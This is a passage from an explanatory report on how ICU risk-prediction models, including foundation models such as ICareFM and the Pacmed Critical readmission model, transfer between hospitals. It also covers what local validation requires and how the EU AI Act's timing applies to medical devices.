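To see where the square root comes from, write n for the number of local patients and N for the number of outside ones, and suppose that scores rise with the logarithm of each:

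local model: score = a + b · ln n

outside model: score = c + (b/2) · ln N

Doubling n adds b · ln 2. Quadrupling N adds (b/2) · ln 4, which is the same amount. The two models score equally when

n = k · √N

where k = e^((c − a)/b) is a constant for that hospital and task. The left side is the local patient equivalence.

If 400,000 outside stays produce a model worth 5,000 local patients, then under the square-root rule 1.6 million stays would be worth 10,000 local patients and 6.4 million would be worth 20,000. The starting figure is plausible, since Londschien and colleagues found values of about 1,500 to 15,000 for most of their databases. ICareFM's collection grew from 650,000 stays to 1.1 million, which would multiply the number of local patients the model is worth by √1.69, an increase of 30%.

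The rule depends only on the number of patients, although another 100,000 stays from Boston would presumably help a hospital in Kampala less than 100,000 stays from East Africa. The constant k can also be tiny. For the children in PICdb, about 400,000 mostly adult patients were worth fewer than 100 local ones. If k stayed the same, it would take 40 million such patients to be worth 1,000 local children. A smaller number of children from other hospitals would almost certainly help more.

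### The test in Stuttgart

ICareFM's strongest result comes from Robert Bosch Krankenhaus, a hospital in Stuttgart. Fuchs and colleagues harmonised its records with the 15 other datasets and compared ICareFM with local models on seven prediction tasks. According to CAIM, an adapted ICareFM outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 of the hospital's stays.

That is a very large number of local stays, given that Amsterdam's database holds about 23,000 from 13 years. In the nine-database study, outside data stopped helping once a hospital had between 10,000 and 50,000 patients of its own. In Stuttgart, the pretrained model was still ahead beyond that range.

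How relevant this is to another hospital depends on how the model was adapted. Fuchs describes the model as "staged-adapted" but does not define the term. It probably means that the researchers continued training the model in steps on Stuttgart's patients. The 2024 study tested two versions of continued training in Bern, retraining either the whole network or only its last layer.

The number of local patients used in the adaptation matters even more than the method. If the researchers used a few hundred, ICareFM can replace decades of record-keeping. If they used all 60,000, the result shows that pretraining still helps when there is a very large local dataset, which is useful to know but no help to a hospital with few records.

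The square-root rule supports the second reading, or something close to it. Even if 400,000 outside stays were worth 15,000 local patients, the top of the range in the nine-database study, it would take 6.4 million outside stays to match 60,000 local patients, and ICareFM's collection has 1.1 million. Unless ICareFM uses its data much more efficiently than the earlier models did, a good part of its advantage must have come from adaptation to local patients.

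The test was also not fully independent, because Fuchs, one of ICareFM's developers, works at the Bosch Health Campus. The hospital in Stuttgart is European and well equipped, similar in many ways to those that supplied the training data. Success there is therefore weaker evidence that the model would work in a children's unit or a ward with paper charts.

### Smaller and more general pretrained models

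Pretraining can help even with fewer than a million stays. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* describes a much smaller model pretrained on several pooled databases. It uses a *bi-axial transformer*, which relates each value to values at other times and of other variables. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict death in a database not used in pretraining, where it beat models trained only on that database's labelled patients.

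The advantage was largest when labelled patients were few. One version of the paper reports gains mainly below 5,000 patients, and another gives a figure of around 10,000. This is roughly consistent with the nine-database study, where outside data were worth a few thousand local patients, although the models and tasks differ.

A pretrained model may not need to come from medicine. In *Can one model fit all?* (Pucher, Dada and colleagues, 2026), general forecasting models transferred better between hospitals than models built for single clinical tasks. Chronos-2, a general forecasting model, did less well in the PhysioWorld tests described earlier. Both studies concern forecasts of future measurements, and a good forecast of heart rate does not by itself give a well-calibrated risk of death.

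### Training without moving the records

Open databases will soon run out as a source of more varied data, because most hospitals can't publish their records. *Federated training* lets these hospitals contribute without sharing their records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the parameters to a central server. The server averages them and returns the result to every hospital, and the cycle repeats.

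Suppose hospitals with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 stays finish a training round with values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for the same parameter. If the server weights each hospital by its number of stays, the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The largest hospital has most of the influence, so a federated model can learn that hospital's particular practices, as a pooled model can. Equal weights would reduce this effect but give more influence to small and noisy datasets.

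Federated training solves a legal problem but not the clinical one. The hospitals still have to agree on variables, units and outcome definitions, and it is harder to check that they have done so when no one can see all the records. For example, Bern stores urine output as a rate and Amsterdam stores it as volumes, which a researcher can notice by looking at both databases but not from the parameters sent to the server. The parameters can also reveal information about patients, so hospitals may need extra protection, such as random noise, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

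### Unseen hospitals and bedside trials

*Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* notes that most earlier ICU benchmarks tested models only at the centre where they were trained. Testing at another hospital can look stricter than it is if researchers hold back that hospital's outcomes but include its unlabelled records in pretraining. The model has then already learned how often the hospital's nurses chart a pulse and which blood tests its doctors order, so the hospital is no longer new to it. A proper test excludes the hospital's data from both pretraining and supervised training.

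ICareFM's developers tested it on hospitals left out of its training. But nearly everyone in this field uses the same few open databases, and a group that has worked with them for years knows what works there, even when it leaves one out of training. New data like Stuttgart's are a better check, and other researchers need access to the model to repeat that check elsewhere. In September 2025, *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* reported that neither ICareFM nor its code was open. Burger and colleagues plan to put the harmonised dataset on PhysioNet as a single download.

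Doctors raise a more basic objection in *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility safety or effectiveness*, a viewpoint in *Critical Care Medicine*. They point out that researchers have published hundreds of ICU models, but hospitals have used only a handful at the bedside and tested even fewer in rigorous trials. They accept that a foundation model could perform better and work in more places. But local patient equivalence only measures how well a model predicts, so a trial would still be needed to find out whether patients do better when doctors see its predictions.

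Zero-shot use would also bring back the threshold problem of the 2019 sepsis competition. A hospital that used ICareFM for a new task without any labelled patients could rank its patients, but it would have no local outcomes for setting the alarm threshold.

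## A readmission model used in Dutch hospitals

Few ICU prediction models are used in patient care, but Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) report in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* that three Dutch hospitals use one called Pacmed Critical. It estimates the chance that a patient will return to the ICU or die within seven days of moving to an ordinary ward, and doctors can consult it when deciding whether to discharge someone from the ICU. It has the CE mark it needs to be sold in the European Union.

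The model consists of boosted decision trees. Its developers trained it on records from 2004 to 2021 at Amsterdam UMC, the university hospital that is the source of the open Amsterdam database. It had an AUROC of 0.78 at that hospital.

### From Amsterdam to Leiden

de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested the Amsterdam model at Leiden University Medical Center, another Dutch university hospital about 40 km away. The patients looked much alike. Their average age was 63 in Amsterdam and 62 in Leiden, and about 70% at both hospitals received drugs to support their blood pressure or heart. Leiden had more planned surgery (47% of admissions, against 36%) and shorter stays, and it used another company's record software.

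The researchers kept 10,052 Leiden admissions from 2011 to 2019, of which 577 (5.7%) were followed by readmission or death within a week. They then tested the original model and three retrained versions on patients from 2018 and 2019.

| Model | AUROC (95% interval) | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Amsterdam model | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| Retrained on Leiden 2011–2015 | 0.79 (0.76–0.82) | 0.95 | 0.07 |
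| Retrained on Leiden 2011–2017 | 0.79 (0.76–0.83) | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| Retrained on all Leiden years (cross-validated) | 0.79 (0.75–0.82) | 0.99 | −0.03 |

The slope b and intercept a come from fitting a line between predicted and actual risk, both as log odds:

log odds of the actual risk = a + b · log odds of the predicted risk

A perfectly calibrated model has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a positive intercept with a slope near 1 means they are too low overall.

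All the calibration figures in the table are for the models after isotonic regression. Before that, calibration was poor, and even the models trained in Leiden gave predictions that were too extreme and too low overall. Recalibration made the Amsterdam model about as well calibrated as the Leiden models, but its AUROC was still only 0.72.

Five years of Leiden data were enough to reach 0.79, and two more years did not improve this. But the retrained models also had new inputs, such as the treating specialty and the blood flow through a dialysis machine, so some of the gain may come from these inputs and not from training on local patients. Retraining on the original inputs alone would have separated the two effects.

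The improvement also doesn't extend to every patient. The final model's AUROC was 0.79 for surgical patients, who made up 79% of the Leiden admissions, but 0.62 for internal medicine patients. The interval for internal medicine patients ran from 0.44 to 0.79, so the model may be no better than guessing for them.

To estimate what the difference in AUROC is worth, de Hond and colleagues calculated the *net benefit*. It counts correct warnings and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

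net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · p / (1 − p)

TP is the number of correct warnings, FP the number of false ones, n the number of patients, and p the risk above which doctors would keep a patient in the ICU. Choosing p = 10% means accepting nine unnecessary longer stays to catch one patient who would have been readmitted or died. If a model flags 30 of the 57 such patients among 1,000 discharges, along with 135 others, its net benefit is 0.030 − 0.135 / 9 = 0.015. The retrained model achieved this net benefit at the 10% threshold, and the original achieved about 0.010. The difference is equivalent to five more correct warnings per 1,000 discharges, with no more false ones. The researchers describe net benefit as a reduction in readmissions and deaths, but this holds only if a longer stay prevents every readmission or death that the model correctly predicts.

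### One model for several hospitals

Retraining at each new site takes time and money, so Dam and colleagues asked whether a single model could serve several hospitals. They used data from 44,837 patients at three hospitals: Amsterdam UMC, OLVG (a large teaching hospital, also in Amsterdam) and Maasstad Ziekenhuis in Rotterdam. They trained one model for each hospital and a pooled model on OLVG and Maasstad together, leaving out Amsterdam UMC.

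| Tested on | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Amsterdam UMC model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | **0.709** | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.709 |
| OLVG | 0.689 | **0.740** | 0.710 | 0.740 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.697 | 0.705 | **0.765** | 0.711 |

The pooled model did as well as the local models at the two hospitals that supplied its training data. Pooling helped little at a third hospital, Amsterdam UMC, where the pooled model scored 0.054 below the local model and only 0.006 above the better of the two single-hospital models.

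Most of the loss at Amsterdam UMC comes from patients who have just had heart surgery, who make up about half of its ICU patients. OLVG has a similar share, while Maasstad does no heart surgery. The next table gives the average predicted risk at Amsterdam UMC for each group.

| Amsterdam UMC patients | Actual rate | Own model | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Pooled model | AUROC, own | AUROC, pooled |
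|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After heart surgery | 2.2% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 0.773 | 0.759 |
| All others | 9.2% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 9.3% | 0.681 | 0.666 |
| Everyone | 5.9% | 5.8% | 6.8% | 10.0% | 8.1% | 0.765 | 0.711 |

Within each group, the pooled model ranks patients almost as well as the local one. It fails when ranking heart surgery patients against other patients, because it estimates the heart surgery patients' risk at about three times the true level, close to that of the others. The AUROC for the whole unit also includes these comparisons.

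A single correction for the whole hospital would not fix this, because it would leave the predictions in the same order. The prevalence correction from the first section would work better if applied only to heart patients. Their predicted odds need to be multiplied by about 0.31, which turns a prediction of 10% into 3.3%. The other patients' predictions need almost no change.

The OLVG model's error is the most instructive because that model was trained on thousands of heart surgery patients. It gave Amsterdam UMC's heart patients an average risk of 8.5%, compared with 4.7% for OLVG's own, so they looked sicker from their readings. But they returned to the ICU or died about half as often (2.2% against 4.3%). This is a concept shift, at least in terms of the recorded inputs. Dam and colleagues point out that OLVG operates mostly through small incisions and that each hospital has its own fixed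 routine for admitting and discharging these patients.

Local routine also affects which inputs a model relies on. The most important input to the Amsterdam UMC model was whether staff had measured creatine kinase-MB, a blood marker of heart muscle damage. After the researchers removed heart surgery patients from the data, the main inputs were albumin (a blood protein), heart rate and oxygen therapy, similar to those at the other hospitals.

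Dam and colleagues also tested an automatic warning for unfamiliar patients. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct each patient's data, and treated a large reconstruction error as a sign that the patient was unlike the training patients. All the models did worse on the most unusual 1% of patients. But the warning is based only on the inputs, so it would probably miss a patient whose readings are familiar but carry a different risk, as in the OLVG model's case.

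Pacmed had a financial interest in both Dutch studies. It employed or paid several of the researchers, and Amsterdam UMC receives royalties from it. Both studies still report the model's weaknesses.

### What a wrong estimate does at the bedside

If the estimated risk of readmission or death is too low, a doctor may send a patient to a ward where nurses check vital signs much less often. Patients who leave intensive care too early are more likely to return, stay longer overall and die more often. The Maasstad model would create this risk at OLVG. Among OLVG's patients who had not had heart surgery, it predicted 67 readmissions or deaths per 1,000, but 108 occurred.

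If the model overestimates a patient's risk, the patient may spend another night in a bed that someone else needs. At Amsterdam UMC, the pooled model predicted 68 events per 1,000 heart surgery patients, but 22 occurred. A doctor who hesitated to discharge patients with a predicted risk above 5% would keep many people who were ready to leave. Because heart surgery patients fill so many of the unit's beds, this could also delay the next day's operations.

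Doctors can overrule the estimate, and experienced ones would know that most patients recover quickly from routine heart surgery. But if the tool is often wrong about half of a unit's patients, doctors have a reason to ignore it for the rest. Nobody has yet shown in a trial how Pacmed Critical affects patients, and Dam and colleagues call for prospective studies.

### Dresden and Boston

Two studies from 2026 moved other models into or out of European ICUs. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compares data from 25,062 patients at the university hospital in Dresden, Germany, with MIMIC-IV. The researchers trained six types of model on each dataset and tested them on the other, using 28 routine measurements and no treatments. The table shows how much AUROC the models lost relative to their score on the dataset they were trained on, and which types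 lost the least and the most.

| Outcome | Dresden to Boston: smallest loss | Largest loss | Boston to Dresden: smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU | 0.065 (logistic regression) | 0.115 (neural network) | 0.061 (logistic regression) | 0.102 (neural network) |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.008 (logistic regression) | 0.089 (neural network) | 0.150 (logistic regression) | 0.201 (boosted trees) |
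| Readmission within 72 hours | 0.012 (decision tree) | 0.096 (neural network) | 0.043 (logistic regression) | 0.092 (boosted trees) |

A model's score can drop only slightly after a move because the model was weak to begin with, so the researchers also compared the scores after the move. A logistic regression or an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up one curve per variable, always scored highest. For predicting death, the explainable boosting machine transferred best in both directions. In Dresden, before the move, it scored 0.893, barely below the 0.897 of ordinary boosted trees.

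Simple models also make it easier to see what goes wrong. Dresden records room air as 21% oxygen for patients who are not on a ventilator, while Boston has no value for nearly half of its patients. The Boston models learned that a lower share of oxygen means a higher risk of death, and the Dresden models learned the opposite. The two sets of models also learned opposite associations for albumin, which Dam and colleagues found to be the most consistent predictor across the Dutch hospitals. A model like Pacmed Critical could therefore misinterpret one of its main inputs in Dresden.

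Adding all 55,832 Boston training patients to the Dresden data stopped helping once there were about 500 Dresden patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for the explainable boosting machine and 4,250 for boosted trees. These thresholds are much lower than in the nine-database study, probably because the researchers mixed the two groups instead of refitting an outside model, so Boston's patients far outnumbered Dresden's.

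### Death and discharge in four databases

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) examines how two recurrent networks trained on MIMIC-IV data from Boston transfer to the Amsterdam, eICU and Bern databases. One network predicts death in the ICU, and the other predicts discharge within 48 hours. The researchers work at a hospital in Tarragona, but the study includes no patients from there. The table compares the Boston model unchanged, a model trained only on local patients, and the Boston model after retraining on local patients.

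| Tested on | Death: unchanged | Local only | Retrained | Discharge: unchanged | Local only | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.963 | 0.974 | 0.651 | 0.823 | 0.815 |
| eICU | 0.834 | 0.950 | 0.955 | 0.552 | 0.716 | 0.698 |
| Bern | 0.868 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.570 | 0.759 | 0.734 |

The scores for death are so high because the models use data from the last 48 hours of each stay, when a dying patient looks very different from one about to leave. The retrained models scored between 0.82 and 0.91 with data ending 24 hours earlier, and between 0.73 and 0.79 with data ending 72 hours earlier.

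Pardo and colleagues attribute the drop to 0.489 in Amsterdam to real differences between the patients. These differences seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Boston model for predicting death in the four-database study scored 0.816 there. The unchanged model kept Boston's scaling of the variables, whereas every retrained version used scaling recalculated from the new database. Testing the unchanged model with the new scaling would have shown how much of the recovery came from retraining.

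For predicting death, retraining the Boston model beat training from scratch by only 0.005 to 0.015 in AUROC. Its main advantage was that it avoided failed training runs. About one in four or five networks trained from scratch on eICU, Bern or Boston data failed to learn properly, with AUROCs as low as 0.61. For predicting discharge, starting from the Boston model brought no consistent benefit.

Outside data appear less useful in the Dresden study than in this one, but the results are compatible. Pardo and colleagues had at least 6,600 local training stays at every site, more than were needed in Dresden to make Boston's data unnecessary, so the gains from outside data were small. In both studies, models from Boston also transferred poorly when the outcome depended on how a hospital organises its care. In Dresden, their performance fell most when predicting length of stay, and Pardo and colleagues'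 unchanged discharge model scored only 0.55 to 0.65 at the three new sites. Readmission, which Pacmed Critical predicts, is partly this kind of outcome, because it depends on when a unit discharges patients and how well the wards can look after them.

### What a new hospital has to test

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that no number of successful tests can show that a model works everywhere, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. It recommends testing at many sites to learn how much performance varies. One model that predicted death from COVID-19 had an average AUROC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. At a new site, the expected range was 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of observed to expected deaths.

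Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *All models are local*, saying that external validation "may not even be necessary". They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it, and regularly afterwards. A hospital without past records can run the model in *silent mode*, in which staff record its predictions without showing them to doctors and later compare them with what happened. Youssef and colleagues reject relying on a test at a similar hospital, because there is no proven way to measure similarity. The Leiden result supports them, since the model scored 0.07 below the local one even though the two hospitals looked alike on paper.

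The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Van Calster and colleagues also recommend testing a model locally before use and monitoring it afterwards. Some of the disagreement is about terminology. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) counts a test on new patients from the target population as external validation, while Youssef and colleagues would call it local. Both terms fit the Leiden test, which was external for the model's developers but local for the hospital.

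Repeated checks matter because calibration can drift while the AUROC holds steady. Between 2001 and 2011, the death rate predicted by EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, rose from 5.6% to 7.6% in Britain and Ireland, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The score's AUROC showed no lasting decline.

But local checks can mislead once doctors act on a model's predictions. If they keep a high-risk patient for another day and the patient recovers, the predicted readmission is not in the records. A useful model can then appear to overestimate risk, and recalibrating it would weaken its warnings.

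Small hospitals have a harder problem because they record few readmissions and deaths. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. Maasstad's records supplied about 690 eligible patients a year, and about 49 of them returned to the ICU or died within a week, so a proper test would need two to four years of data. With one year's patients, chance can move an AUROC of 0.71 by about 0.08 in either direction, which is more than the loss in Leiden.

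Recalibration needs less data than retraining. Pardo and colleagues suggest that a hospital's own data team could recalibrate their mortality model by fitting the slope and intercept to 6 to 12 months of admissions. The team would check the fit every quarter and refit if, for example, the ratio of observed to expected deaths left the range from 0.8 to 1.25. If Maasstad used the same range for a readmission model, even a perfectly calibrated model would fall outside it by chance in about one check in eight, with a full year of patients in each check.

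Training a model from scratch is even harder. Dam and colleagues calculate that a model with their 52 inputs needs 7,300 to 8,800 patients, which is 11 to 13 years of admissions at Maasstad. OLVG's model scored 0.705 at Maasstad, against 0.709 for Maasstad's own, so Maasstad could have used it after recalibration. Showing this required Maasstad's own long records.

So the case for skipping outside tests is strongest for large hospitals, which can test the model themselves. A small hospital can detect only a large failure within a year or two, and has to rely on results from other hospitals to detect smaller ones.

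### The European rule on setting

Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act, in the text published in 2024, covers the data used to train, validate and test AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As far as a system's purpose requires, these data must take into account the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which it is meant to be used.

The article does not require a test at each hospital that buys a model, so a lot depends on how regulators interpret "setting". Geography alone would be a weak criterion, because OLVG and Amsterdam UMC are in the same city and OLVG's model still scored 0.060 below the local one. Regulators could read "contextual" and "functional" as covering a difference such as a heart surgery programme.

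As of December 2026, the rule does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the high-risk requirements. These will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that these products include AI medical devices. Official technical standards are also late. By October 2026 the EU had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, so developers have no agreed way to show that their data suit a setting.

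Until 2028, developers need to satisfy only the existing medical device rules. De Hond and colleagues noted in 2023 that CE certification did not require information on how a model performs at other hospitals or whether it needs retraining there.

The 2028 date may not hold for medical devices, because the EU is also revising its device rules. In September 2026, Germany's association of testing and certification companies, TÜV, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The European Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).
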